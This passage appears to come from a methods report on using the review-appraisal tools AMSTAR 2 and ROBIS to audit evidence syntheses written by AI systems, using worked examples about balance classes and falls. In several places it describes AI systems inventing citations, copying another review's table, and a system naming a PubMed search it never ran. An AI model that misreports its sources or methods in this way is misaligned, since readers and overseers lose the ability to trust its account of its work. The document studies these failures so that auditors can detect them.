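- 2.4: yes. They searched in all languages, with no limits on date or format.
- 2.5: yes. Two people selected the studies independently.

A rater who works in falls prevention might know that another team recently searched the registers and found only two unpublished trials, with 90 participants in total. If weights are roughly proportional to participants, these trials would have about 2% of the total weight. Even if falls had been 20% more common in the groups assigned to classes, the pooled reduction would only shrink from 22% to 21%. The rater can record this reasoning and judge the concern to be low, despite the "probably no".

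If the other team had instead found five unpublished trials with 3,000 participants, the answers to the five questions would be the same, but the concern should be high. A rater who knows nothing about unpublished trials has no basis for either judgement and should choose "unclear". ROBIS leaves this step to the rater mainly because the same omission can be trivial in one review and serious in another. This is also why Kolaski and colleagues suggest that ROBIS works best for raters who know something about the topic.

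Some users rate each domain by counting unfavourable answers. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* rated a domain "low" if all the answers were favourable, "unclear" if one was unfavourable or "no information", and "high" if more than one was. *Performance of blood concentrates in controlling inflammatory signs and symptoms* used the same rule for domains, then rated a whole review high if any domain was high. It added a "moderate" category, which ROBIS doesn't have. Counting is easier to repeat, but it ignores how serious a problem is. It would rate domain 2 unclear in every version of the balance-class example, whether the missing trials had 90 participants, 3,000 or an unknown number. Whiting and colleagues warn against turning ROBIS answers into a quality score.

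### Phase 3: the overall judgement

The rater now considers whether the review's conclusions properly account for any concerns raised in phase 2. The answer to question A is "yes" if they do, or if phase 2 raised no concerns. A review with serious flaws can therefore still be at low risk of bias.

Suppose the five large unpublished trials exist, so the concern in domain 2 is high. If the authors conclude that balance classes reduce falls by 22%, the answer to question A is "no". They could instead conclude that published trials suggest a benefit, but acknowledge that they didn't look for unpublished ones and that the true effect may be much smaller. The rater could then answer "yes" and, if questions B and C raise no problems, judge the review to be at low risk of bias.

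The 22% estimate is equally biased in both versions. The caveat helps people who read the conclusion, but not those who copy the number into a guideline or another analysis. An auditor concerned about missing studies should therefore report the domain 2 rating as well as the overall one. Whiting and colleagues recommend that overviews and guidelines summarise the ratings for every domain.

Question B is about whether the authors considered how well the studies they found fit their own question. For instance, most trials in a review of older people living at home might have taken place in care homes. This differs from phase 1, where the rater compares the review with the target question.

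Question C covers selective emphasis based on statistical significance. Suppose a review of balance classes measured falls, fractures, hospital admissions, fear of falling and walking speed, and found a statistically significant effect only on walking speed. Its abstract opens by saying that the classes "significantly improve mobility" and mentions falls in the last sentence. Every number may be correct, but the answer is "no" because significance determined which result came first. Lunny and colleagues, who rated 200 reviews with both tools, found that review authors often overstated their results by highlighting only the positive ones.

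Question C asks only about emphasis based on statistical significance, but a review can also slant its conclusions by playing down harms or using flattering adjectives. Lunny and colleagues read the question broadly, to include any unbalanced presentation of the results. Raters who want to do the same should put this broader reading in their decision rules.

ROBIS has no formula for combining the three answers with the domain ratings. Lunny et al. (2024) note that assessors decide how to reach the overall judgement, whereas the AMSTAR 2 guidance prescribes the method. For example, Perry and colleagues used ROBIS to rate two colic reviews, one of probiotics and one of manual therapy. They gave both reviews low concern in the first three domains and high concern in the fourth, but judged the first review to be at low risk overall and the second unclear.

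They also rated a review of acupuncture for colic unclear overall, despite low concern in all four domains. When they applied AMSTAR 2 to the same review, they noted that its authors had run all the included trials themselves and hadn't explained how they handled this conflict of interest. ROBIS has no question about conflicts of interest, so a rater who thinks one has biased a review has to account for it in the overall judgement.

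Perry and colleagues' most extreme example is a fibromyalgia review rated at low risk of bias overall despite high concern in three domains and unclear concern in the fourth. The example needs some caution, because they show ten fibromyalgia reviews at low risk in their table but report seven in their text.

### What each tool covers

Swierz and colleagues compared 16 items from AMSTAR 2 with 21 from ROBIS and found that 26 of the 37 address the same or similar matters. The seven ROBIS questions without a match are marked "None" in the table above. The four unmatched AMSTAR 2 items are 3 (explaining the choice of study designs), 7 (listing excluded studies), 10 (funding of the primary studies) and 16 (the review authors' conflicts of interest).

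Lunny and colleagues also included questions A, B and C. They found nine ROBIS questions with no counterpart in AMSTAR 2: 1.2 and 1.5 on eligibility criteria, 2.4 on search restrictions, 3.3 and 3.5 on data collection and appraisal, 4.1 and 4.2 on the synthesis, and B and C from phase 3. Three AMSTAR 2 items (7, 10 and 16) had no counterpart in ROBIS. The two lists differ partly because the result depends on how closely two items must agree to count as a match. Swierz and colleagues did not match item 3 with question 1.4, since explaining a choice of study designs isn't the same as making appropriate restrictions. Lunny and colleagues list neither as unmatched, although their conclusion describes the rationale for study designs as unique to AMSTAR 2. They also describe question 2.4 as covered by item 4 in one place and as unmatched in another.

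Matching items in the two tools can produce different answers. Swierz and colleagues measured how often the tools agreed using AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement and 0 as chance level. AC1 was 0.99 for the items on protocols but 0.18 for AMSTAR 2 item 15 and ROBIS question 4.5. Item 15 covers only publication bias, while a review might satisfy question 4.5 with a sensitivity analysis, such as repeating the meta-analysis without the weakest trials. The high figures for other items may partly reflect the sample, since agreement is easy to reach when nearly every review fails. Only 1% of the reviews were rated high on AMSTAR 2, and 3% were at low risk of bias on ROBIS.

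Neither tool includes a question about the certainty of the evidence or whether a review reports absolute effects. A 22% relative reduction in the risk of falling could mean seven fewer people falling in every 100 or seven fewer in every 1,000, depending on how common falls are.

### When the tools give opposite verdicts

Lunny and colleagues compared the overall ratings of their 200 reviews, counting "high" and "moderate" on AMSTAR 2 as favourable. The tools disagreed on 18 reviews, or 9%. The totals they published are enough to work out which tool was stricter:

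| | ROBIS: low risk | ROBIS: high risk |
|---|---|---|
| AMSTAR 2: high or moderate | 37 | 17 |
| AMSTAR 2: low or critically low | 1 | 145 |

In 17 of the 18 disagreements, the review had a favourable AMSTAR 2 rating but a high risk of bias on ROBIS. Those 17 were 31% of the 54 reviews with a favourable AMSTAR 2 rating. Only one of the 38 reviews at low risk on ROBIS had an unfavourable AMSTAR 2 rating. The 9% disagreement rate understates how much the tools differ, because most reviews failed on both.

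Lunny and colleagues attribute the split to items that appear in only one tool. Of the 18 reviews, 12 failed AMSTAR 2 item 3, seven failed item 10, and ten did not report on the restrictions covered by ROBIS questions 1.4 and 1.5. The AMSTAR 2 items can't explain much of the split because neither is critical. Failing both would only lower a review from high to moderate, which still counted as favourable. Reviews also commonly fail item 3, even Cochrane reviews, which made up 15 of the 18. The ROBIS questions are a more plausible cause, at least for the ten reviews that failed them.

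The raters' strictness may also have contributed. They judged 162 reviews to be at high risk and 38 at low risk, and never used "unclear" for a whole review. Raters who used it would have had fewer direct contradictions. The sample also included 54 non-intervention reviews, which AMSTAR 2 was not designed to assess.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends on what the rater most needs to find out, and on what they already know.

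| Priority | Tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing studies | ROBIS, plus AMSTAR 2 item 7 | Domain 2 and questions 1.4, 1.5 and 4.1 cover several ways of losing studies, but ROBIS doesn't require a list of excluded studies |
| Slanted conclusions | ROBIS | Questions A and C cover unacknowledged flaws and selective emphasis |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | AMSTAR 2 | Items 10 and 16 have no ROBIS counterpart |
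| Speed | AMSTAR 2 | It has fewer questions and a fixed rule for the overall rating |
| A rater who doesn't know the subject | AMSTAR 2 | The rater relies less on judging whether a flaw changed the result |
| Reviews of diagnosis, prognosis or causes of disease | ROBIS | AMSTAR 2 is only for interventions |

*The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food* is an example of choosing a tool to suit the purpose. The researchers had planned to use AMSTAR 2, but they had already excluded industry-funded research and used item 4 to define which reviews were eligible, so the items on those points would have added little. They switched to ROBIS because they wanted to consider how the methods affected the findings.

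Missing studies and slanted conclusions are the main concerns in an audit of AI syntheses, which favours ROBIS, but the raters may be non-experts, which favours AMSTAR 2. Kolaski and colleagues consider AMSTAR 2 more practical for novices because raters in several studies found its questions and guidance clearer. Perry and colleagues say that AMSTAR 2 requires knowledge of trial design but not expertise in systematic reviews, and they recommend ROBIS for experienced reviewers.

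As a compromise, a non-expert could answer the AMSTAR 2 items and ROBIS question C, which mostly requires comparing the abstract with the results. Someone who knows the subject could then judge the eligibility restrictions and the search. This suggestion is based on the content of the tools and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

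## Adapting the items to a synthesis written by an AI system

AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS were designed for reviews by human authors, so they assume that a methods section describes work somebody did and that two reviewers who agree about a study have each read it. Neither assumption is safe for an AI synthesis. Most of the items still work, but some need to be reinterpreted, and a rater can answer a few of them only with records that many AI products don't provide.

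The table sorts all 16 AMSTAR 2 items and 24 ROBIS questions on this basis. The sorting is inferred from the items' wording and how AI systems work, and it still needs testing.

| | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1, 3, 4 (sources), 8–15 | 1.2–1.5, 2.1, 2.2, 3.2, 3.4, 4.3–4.6, A, B, C |
| New reading | 2, 5, 6, 16 | 1.1, 2.5, 3.1, 3.5, 4.2 |
| Needs a retrieval log or list of exclusions | 4 (search terms and limits), 7 | 2.3, 2.4, 3.3, 4.1 |

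### Items that carry over unchanged

Most items concern content a rater can see on the page, so it makes little difference whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A clear question about balance classes, for example, includes a population, intervention, comparison and outcome. But chat users often leave one of these out, and the system may fill the gap without flagging it. The rater should judge the question the synthesis answers, even if it differs from the one the user typed.

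The standard for search sources is also the same. An agent needs trial registers to find unpublished studies just as a librarian does, and a general web search cannot replace a bibliographic database. The rater should note whether anything besides the model's own text shows that the system searched the sources it names. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues asked six chatbots to search PubMed in 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that it had no access to the database. A system without access could instead answer from memory and name PubMed in its methods.

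The items on appraising primary studies (9, 12 and 13) keep their meaning because poor allocation concealment biases a trial no matter who summarises it. But item 9 covers only the choice of method, and a model can choose a good method and apply it badly. Sollini and colleagues gave documents on how to assess risk of bias to a customised version of ChatGPT, then compared its ratings of 18 studies with their own. The two sets of ratings agreed on 56%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.29. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) collected three earlier tests, in which between 10% and 56% of the models' risk-of-bias judgements were wrong.

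Items 11, 12 and 15 apply only to meta-analyses, so a chat answer that describes its studies in words is not rated on them, even though two of the three are critical. Shea and colleagues warn raters to watch for selective highlighting when a review does not pool its results. Item 13 and ROBIS questions A and C are especially useful for short AI answers, because even the shortest answer has a conclusion to judge.

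### Items that need a new reading

For a human review, AMSTAR 2 item 2 and ROBIS question 1.1 depend on a protocol. The nearest equivalent for an AI synthesis is a plan that the system saves before its first search, with the time recorded by the software. The plan should contain the same elements as a human protocol. For a full "yes" on item 2, the user should also store the plan where they can't alter it later, in place of registration. The plan also provides the evidence for ROBIS question 4.2, on planned analyses.

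A saved plan offers less protection than the protocol for a human-written review because an AI synthesis is easy to repeat. Suppose a manufacturer of balance boards wants a glowing summary, and each run has a 20% chance of producing one. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting at least one glowing summary in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The manufacturer can then publish that run with its plan, which was in fact saved before the search. The rater should therefore ask for a record of every run on the question, and answer "partial yes" at most if there isn't one.

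Some systems also write part of their rules after the search. In *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the user confirms the eligibility criteria, and an agent then reads the titles and opening lines of up to 200 of the records found and drafts more detailed screening guidance. This isn't necessarily a fault, since human reviewers also refine their criteria on a sample, and ReviewPilot's users must approve the guidance before screening starts. But the guidance includes tie-breaking rules, which could exclude a study that the original criteria would have admitted, so the rater should compare the guidance with those criteria.

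Duplicate selection (item 5) protects a review because two people seldom make all the same mistakes. If two screeners each wrongly reject 10% of the eligible studies, independently, and the review keeps any study that either accepts, it loses only 1%. Two runs of one model might also reject 10% each, but with the same 8% of eligible studies rejected every time, perhaps because their abstracts mention only "tai chi". The review would then still lose about 8%.

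The two runs also agree on 96% of the eligible studies, compared with 82% for the two people. A rater who looked only at agreement would pass the model, since item 5 requires only 80% agreement on a sample, but high agreement is reassuring only when the screeners' errors are independent.

A rater should answer "no" to items 5 and 6 if the only check was a second run of the same model. "Yes" requires that a person independently repeated the work, or at least the sample that the item specifies. Two models from different companies are an intermediate case, since they may have been trained on much the same text. AMSTAR 2 has no "partial yes" for these items, but the matching ROBIS questions (2.5 and 3.1, and 3.5 on appraisal) cover any effort to reduce errors, so "probably yes" may be reasonable there.

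This strict reading of items 5 and 6 can penalise a better process. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, cite a test in which the otto-SR pipeline kept 96.7% of eligible studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. A ROBIS rater can consider such evidence when judging concern about bias, but the AMSTAR 2 answer would still be "no".

Item 16 covers the interests of whoever produced the review, which for an AI synthesis means the person who requested it and the company that provides the system. Flemyng (2025), in a position statement for Cochrane and three partner organisations, notes that commercial interests often drive AI development and that developers are often opaque about limitations. This matters most when the provider has a stake in the answer, as when a company's model summarises the evidence on AI diagnosis. For a "yes" rating, the synthesis should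 name the provider, state who paid for the work, and explain how the user dealt with any relevant interest.

### Items that need a log or a list of exclusions

Xue and colleagues say that the deep research tools in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity do not show which papers they excluded or why, so a rater has nothing to judge for AMSTAR 2 item 7. Kolaski and colleagues pair this item with ROBIS question 4.1, on whether the synthesis includes all the studies it should, because a list of exclusions gives readers more confidence that no eligible study is missing.

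Checking the search terms and limits (part of item 4, and ROBIS questions 2.3 and 2.4) also requires a log. An agent may run dozens of searches and change its terms as it reads, and any description of them in the finished text is only the model's summary. The answer to ROBIS question 3.3, on whether the review collected all relevant results, depends on what the agent opened. If the log shows that it read only the abstract of a trial, it can't have collected results that appear only in the full paper.

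Some pipelines keep these records. For each search, ReviewPilot saves the query, settings, counts and errors. The model then gives every record one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and a one-sentence reason. ReviewPilot drops only records labelled "probably exclude" or "definitely exclude", and keeps a record if the model fails to respond. When a user overrides a decision, the original stays in the history. Xue and colleagues note that the commercial product Elicit also gives reasons for exclusions, so whether an AI synthesis can pass item 7 depends on the product.

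Raters should treat the reasons in such a list more cautiously than the exclusions themselves, because the software records which studies the pipeline excluded but the model writes the reasons. ReviewPilot checks whether each reason refers to a confirmed rule and whether the supporting quote appears in the title or abstract. If either check fails, it flags the exclusion for a person to review, but the study stays excluded in the meantime. A rater can compare a few of the reasons with the eligibility criteria, starting with any that ReviewPilot flagged.

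A detailed log can also contain contradictions. Cruz and colleagues built PARIS, a pipeline of 15 agents that pass saved files to one another, and audited two complete runs. They found incomplete retrieval, counts that changed from one agent to the next, and human checkpoints where decisions were unrecorded or delegated. In one run, PARIS included 123 of 131 records, or 94%. Clark and colleagues included 19 of 3,071 in their own review. PARIS produces broad mapping reviews, which include more records, but such a high proportion may also mean the search was too narrow. A non-expert can make this comparison if the log gives both numbers.

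### Failures that no item covers

Neither tool has an item on whether the cited studies exist. A model could invent a trial and describe its participants, classes, setting and follow-up in enough detail to get a "yes" on AMSTAR 2 item 8.

Sollini and colleagues tested how often chatbots invent studies by asking them to find the studies for a review the team had already published, which covered 18 studies of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer. On 23 February 2025, they tested o3-mini-high (in ChatGPT), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's Le Chat, which returned 95 papers between them. Of these, 43 did not exist, including 30 of Gemini's 34. On 25 April, they tested o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Le Chat and Grok 3. Only one of the 37 papers returned did not exist, but the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only 13 of the 18 studies. The test covered one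 topic and used simple prompts meant to resemble those of inexperienced users.

Invented citations may therefore be much less common now than misattributed ones, where a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Software can't easily catch misattributions. ReviewPilot labels an extracted value "verified" when it finds the excerpt offered as support in the paper, but Xue and colleagues point out that this shows only that the words are present. For example, a trial report might say that falls dropped by 30% among people who attended every class. The excerpt is genuine, but it doesn't support a claim that the classes reduced falls by 30% overall.

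A related problem is that the items mostly cover whether authors followed a procedure, and a system can follow one while making many mistakes. Clark and colleagues searched for studies up to January 2025 that compared generative AI with people on the separate tasks of a review. They measured these errors:

| Task | Studies | Error | Range | Median | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 3 | Relevant studies missed | 68–96% | 91% | ChatGPT, Bing AI, Perplexity |
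| Screening | 9 | Relevant studies wrongly excluded | 1–83% | 28% | GPT-3 to GPT-4 Turbo |
| Data extraction | 5 | Incorrect data | 4–31% | 14% | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 2 |
| Risk of bias | 3 | Incorrect judgements | 10–56% | 27% | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude |

These figures are a poor guide to current systems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Clark and colleagues judged most of the studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias, partly because researchers had adjusted their prompts to improve the results. But more recent models still make mistakes. When Xue and colleagues tested ReviewPilot with gpt-6-luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, its best screening score was 0.776, where 1 means no missed studies and no wrong inclusions.

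Results can also vary between runs. Sollini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 18 papers in February and April 2025 and asked it to fill in a table with 198 entries. It got 92.4% right the first time and 81.8% the second, and the number of papers with no errors fell from nine to three. The provider may have changed the product between the two dates, or the difference may be random, but one run on each date is not enough to tell. Raters apply AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS to a single finished review, so they would not see this variation.

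The researchers couldn't assess Grok's data extraction because it found their published review online and presented the table from it. A system that copies its evidence from an earlier review will also repeat any omissions in that review, and neither AMSTAR 2 nor ROBIS has a question that would reveal the copying.

Finally, AMSTAR 2, ROBIS and PRISMA don't capture which AI tool the reviewers used, its version, the prompts or the human oversight, as Jay, Morgan and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*. Even researchers who study these systems can leave out the version. In their table of 19 studies, Clark and colleagues give only a product name, such as "ChatGPT", for seven. Without the version, another team can't repeat the work or know whether published error rates apply to it.

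An auditor can cover most of these gaps by opening a sample of the citations, comparing each with the sentence it is meant to support, running the question again, and recording the product, version, date and prompt. It makes sense to report the results separately, because an AMSTAR 2 rating that included them would not be comparable with ratings of human reviews.

### A one-page synthesis, audited

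The following invented answer has links to all nine of its studies and comes without a log.

> Balance classes are effective at preventing falls in people over 70. This answer draws on a search of PubMed and Google Scholar, which found nine relevant studies: seven randomised trials and two cohort studies. Most reported fewer falls among people who attended classes, with reductions of 15% to 35%. The largest trial followed 1,100 people for a year and found 31% fewer falls. The larger cohort study, of 6,000 people, had similar results. Some trials were small, and not all used blinded assessors. Classes held at least twice a week seemed to work best. The evidence strongly supports offering balance classes to older people living at home.

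The table gives the answers for the seven critical items. The last column separates faults the rater can see from missing information.

| Item | Answer | Quotation | What is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Protocol | No | None | A plan saved before the search | Not reported |
| 4. Search | No | "a search of PubMed and Google Scholar" | Search terms, and any limits on language or date | Not reported |
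| 7. Exclusions | No | "nine relevant studies" | A list of studies opened and rejected | Not reported |
| 9. Risk of bias in primary studies | No, for both designs | "not all used blinded assessors" | Concealment in the trials; confounding and selection bias in the cohort studies | Not reported |
| 11. Meta-analysis | No meta-analysis | "reductions of between 15% and 35%" | Does not apply | – |
| 13. Interpretation | No | "the evidence strongly supports offering balance classes" | How the trials' weaknesses may have affected the results | Visible |
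| 15. Publication bias | No meta-analysis | "Most reported fewer falls" | Does not apply, although the answer ignores unpublished trials | – |

The synthesis has five critical flaws, so it is rated critically low. Only the flaw in item 13 is visible in the text. If the last sentence had said that the trials point to a benefit but that poor blinding may have exaggerated it, item 13 would be "yes". The rating would still be critically low, entirely because the page leaves out the methods. A thorough synthesis that the system had condensed to one page would get the same rating.

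Raters should keep to the AMSTAR 2 rule of answering "no" when they find no information, so that their ratings remain comparable with published ones, but they should also record the basis for each answer. They can then report, for example, that the synthesis is critically low, with one critical flaw visible and four items not reported, so that readers know the system may have done the unreported work. If a log contradicts the text, for instance by showing that the agent never ran a reported PubMed search, the rater should record a third basis, "contradicted". A contradiction is more serious than an omission because the synthesis has misreported its methods.

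ROBIS already has a separate "no information" answer for this. A rater would use it here for questions 1.1 and 2.3 to 2.5, among others, and could judge the concern in domain 2 to be unclear. The answer to question A would be "no", because the conclusion ignores the trials' weaknesses, so the overall risk of bias would probably be high. Raters still need a decision rule. Whiting and colleagues found that some of the disagreements between two reviewers who piloted ROBIS arose from how each handled missing information.

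Where the rater of a human review could write to the authors, the auditor of an AI synthesis should request the log instead of asking the model. Suppose the log contains a plan with everything needed for "partial yes", saved before the first search. It also lists 12 queries with no limits on language or date, and 13 studies that the agent opened and rejected without giving reasons. Items 2, 4 and 7 then become "partial yes". The plan included an appraisal of the studies, but the log shows no sign of one, so item 9 remains "no" and its basis changes to "visible".

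The synthesis is still rated critically low, since items 9 and 13 are both critical, but the rating now reflects faults in the work. The version with the more cautious last sentence would rise to low. Neither rating would show the most important problem, which is that the synthesis has seven randomised trials, while the human review of the same question, used as an example in earlier sections, had 14.

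### Audits and guidance so far

Researchers have completed several audits of reviews that used AI, but most of those were human reviews with some AI assistance. One team studying AI in health technology assessment (evaluations that inform decisions about which treatments to fund) applied ROBIS to 111 published health reviews whose authors reported using AI. They rated 51 at high risk of bias, 51 at low risk and nine unclear. Screening titles and abstracts accounted for 88 of the 134 uses of AI, and none of the tools was fully autonomous. The ratings can't show whether AI made the reviews better or worse, because the team had no comparison group of reviews without AI and included scoping reviews and evidence maps, which ROBIS was not designed for.

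Bastounis, Lagojda and Sheppard (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, examined 188 reviews that included a statement about AI use. In 92% of them, the authors used AI tools for writing the manuscript. Only 42% referred to a protocol registered in advance, and too few shared their prompts or explained how people had checked the output. These reviews would often fail item 2, but the AI tools probably didn't cause this if the authors mainly used them to write up finished work.

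For a more direct comparison, Jay and colleagues plan to match each AI-assisted review published between 2023 and 2025 with two that report no AI use, and apply AMSTAR 2, PRISMA and, where applicable, ROBIS to all of them. They have also drafted an AI disclosure index that scores six parts: the tool, its version, the stages where the authors used it, the prompts or settings, human oversight and data governance. They also plan to test how much outputs vary between repeated runs and between models. They expect to publish the results in mid-2027.

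The design has two limitations for auditing AI syntheses. Jay and colleagues will exclude reviews without a reproducible search strategy, which rules out most chat answers and deep research reports. They will also add up 13 of the AMSTAR 2 items into a score, although Shea and colleagues advise against total scores. Jay and colleagues defend the score as a way to compare groups of reviews, and will report the standard ratings alongside it.

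Other researchers have focused on what authors should disclose. In *PRISMA-LLM*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) analysed 888 papers on automating reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of papers about software products reported no evaluation of how well the product worked, compared with 9.3% of papers about language models. Their reporting framework starts with a checklist for every review, covering the system and its task, inputs and outputs, human oversight, evaluation and failures, and materials for repeating the work. It then adds technical details at five levels, from off-the-shelf software to teams of agents whose coordination must be logged.

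The levels describe a system's complexity, not its risk. Zabaleta and Lin expect stronger evaluation at any level if the AI can change which studies a review includes, if people check little of its work, or if the system is proprietary. Most AI syntheses meet all three conditions. Users of a commercial deep research tool may be unable to supply the details expected for an agent, because the provider doesn't publish them. PRISMA-LLM is a reporting framework, so a synthesis could satisfy it in full and still be wrong.

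An auditor shouldn't accept a provider's accuracy figure as evidence for items 5 or 6 without checking whether the system was refined on the test data. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies containing 440 tests of language models on review tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.30 for reporting details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report fixing the test set before they refined their prompts. Refining prompts on the same records later used for scoring makes the score too high. Xue and colleagues say that they improved ReviewPilot using scores from their test data, so its results on new topics may be worse.

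Official guidance mainly concerns who is responsible. In the *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025), Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence say that the people conducting a review are responsible for it, including the decision to use AI. They also support RAISE, which gives recommendations for everyone involved, from review authors to AI developers. Cochrane says authors must report their use of AI transparently and ensure that it doesn't compromise the rigour of the review. *ARISMA* (2026), a guideline for AI-assisted reviews, adds that the acceptable role of AI depends on the review's purpose, such as estimating an effect or mapping a field.

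All this guidance assumes that someone who knows review methods takes responsibility for the result. The only person involved in a chat answer or deep research report may be the one who typed the question, who may be unable to judge whether the search was adequate or the exclusions were justified.

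## Whether a good rating means the synthesis is complete and unbiased

Even an expert who applies both tools correctly learns mainly about a synthesis's methods. The auditor wants to know its recall, meaning the share of eligible studies it found, and whether its conclusion is fair. Good methods make high recall and a fair conclusion more likely. For example, a search of three databases and two trial registers usually finds more trials than a search of one database. But the rater judges the search without counting the studies it missed. ROBIS question 2.3, which Cochrane reproduces in a comparison of the tools, concerns whether the search terms were "likely to retrieve as many eligible studies as possible". A rater could reasonably answer "yes" for a search that missed half of the eligible studies.

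Many reviews don't describe their searches well enough for anyone to repeat them. *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (2023) tested whether 453 database searches from 100 reviews could be repeated. Only 10.4% of the repeated searches came within 10% of the original number of results, and six differed by more than 1,000%.

A favourable rating is evidence that a synthesis is complete only if complete syntheses receive it more often than incomplete ones. Suppose half of all syntheses are missing important studies, and raters give a favourable rating to 30% of the complete ones and 20% of the incomplete ones. A synthesis with a favourable rating then has a 60% chance of being complete, up from 50% before the rating. To measure the real percentages, researchers would have to rate many syntheses and find out independently which studies each one had missed.

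### Whether ratings predict a review's results

Gates, Gates and colleagues examined a narrower question, whether ratings are associated with what reviews report. They published the protocol as *Evaluation of the reliability, usability, and applicability of AMSTAR, AMSTAR 2, and ROBIS* (2018) and the results as *Quality and risk of bias appraisals of systematic reviews are inconsistent* (2020). Two raters at each of three centres, in Canada, Germany and Portugal, applied the tools to 30 reviews of randomised trials. The team found no clear relationship between a centre's ratings and the reviews' results or conclusions. They also couldn't tell whether an overview's findings would change if it included only reviews with good ratings.

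This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. A study of 30 reviews has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but only about a 36% chance of detecting one of 0.3. The centres also disagreed on many overall ratings, which would make any association harder to detect.

A clear association would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a review's results can't show whether they are right. If poorly rated reviews reported larger benefits, the cause might be bias, or those reviews might have covered treatments that worked better.

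### How many studies Cochrane reviews miss

Better evidence on completeness comes from tests of otto-SR, a pipeline in which language models screen studies, extract data and assess risk of bias. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues tested it in four phases and compared it with graduate-level researchers in the first two. The agreement figures in the table are for AC2, a version of AC1 that can count close ratings as partial agreement.

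| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: eligible studies kept | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: ineligible records rejected | Same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: correct entries | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Risk of bias: agreement with the reference judgements | 345 studies from 12 reviews | 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the appraisal method | Not compared |
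| Repeating and updating Cochrane reviews: eligible studies found | 146,276 records for 12 reviews | 114 | 64 (original authors) |

The human screeners worked in pairs, which meets AMSTAR 2 item 5, but still excluded 18% of the eligible studies. If their errors had been independent and each pair had kept every study that either person accepted, each screener would have had to reject 43% of the eligible studies for the pair to exclude that many. More likely, they often made the same mistakes, or dropped eligible studies when they discussed their disagreements.

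In the last phase, two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews. The system found 50 more eligible studies than the original authors had, but how much this matters depends on when those studies were published. Cao and colleagues updated the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the 50 may be newer studies that the original reviews could not have included.

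The current abstract doesn't separate newer studies from older ones. Its first version, which Price (2025) reproduced in *Research Article (preprint)*, a post on a library news site, gives a median of 2.0 eligible studies per review "likely missed by the original authors", with an interquartile range of 1 to 6.5. For twelve reviews, that median and interquartile range imply a total of at least 35 such studies.

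If those 35 studies were all available when the original authors searched, the reviews included at most 64 of 99 available studies, a recall of 65%. If all 50 extra studies were available, recall was 64 of 114, or 56%. These are estimates, because "likely missed" may include some newer studies and the counts may have changed between versions. If every extra study was new, the original reviews may have missed nothing.

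The test has other limitations. *meta-pipe* (2026), a paper about another review pipeline, points out that the evaluation of otto-SR used a language model as a judge. The human checks make this less concerning for the Cochrane results. Justin Clark, who led the survey of AI errors described in the previous section, objected in a *Nature* news story excerpted by Price that otto-SR doesn't search for studies. It screens records that a search has retrieved. Any trial the search missed is therefore absent from both the 64 and the 114, so true recall could be lower than either estimate.

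In their abstract, Cao and colleagues don't report AMSTAR 2 ratings for the 12 reviews, but Cochrane reviews usually do well, as they did in Lunny and colleagues' sample. In *An Overview of Reviews on Telemedicine and Telehealth in Dementia Care*, all four Cochrane reviews were rated high, while most of the others were rated critically low. Some of the 12 would therefore probably earn a high rating, yet those reviews may have missed a third or more of the available studies. That would contradict the official meaning of a high rating, which is that the review provides an accurate and comprehensive summary of the available studies. Ratings could still be useful for comparing reviews, since poorly rated ones may miss even more.

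Missing studies matter most if they change the answer. When Cao and colleagues pooled the data from otto-SR, after human checks, two of the 12 reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. A change in significance can be less important than it sounds, because the best estimate of the benefit may stay the same. Suppose a review of balance classes finds a risk ratio of 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.02. New trials could leave the ratio at 0.82 but narrow the interval to between 0.70 and 0.96, which would make the result significant.

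*Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) proposes more informative comparisons, including whether the new estimate lies inside the original confidence interval, whether it is higher or lower than the original, and whether its sign has changed. The balance-class result would count as unchanged on all three.

### Complete evidence, wrong conclusion

A synthesis can include every eligible study and still reach the wrong conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025). They used MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on findings from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 language models the studies behind each finding and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the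 data insufficient.

DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the expert reviews on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models were most accurate when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", and least accurate when it was "uncertain effect". Telling the models to consider each study's design, population and level of evidence didn't solve the problem.

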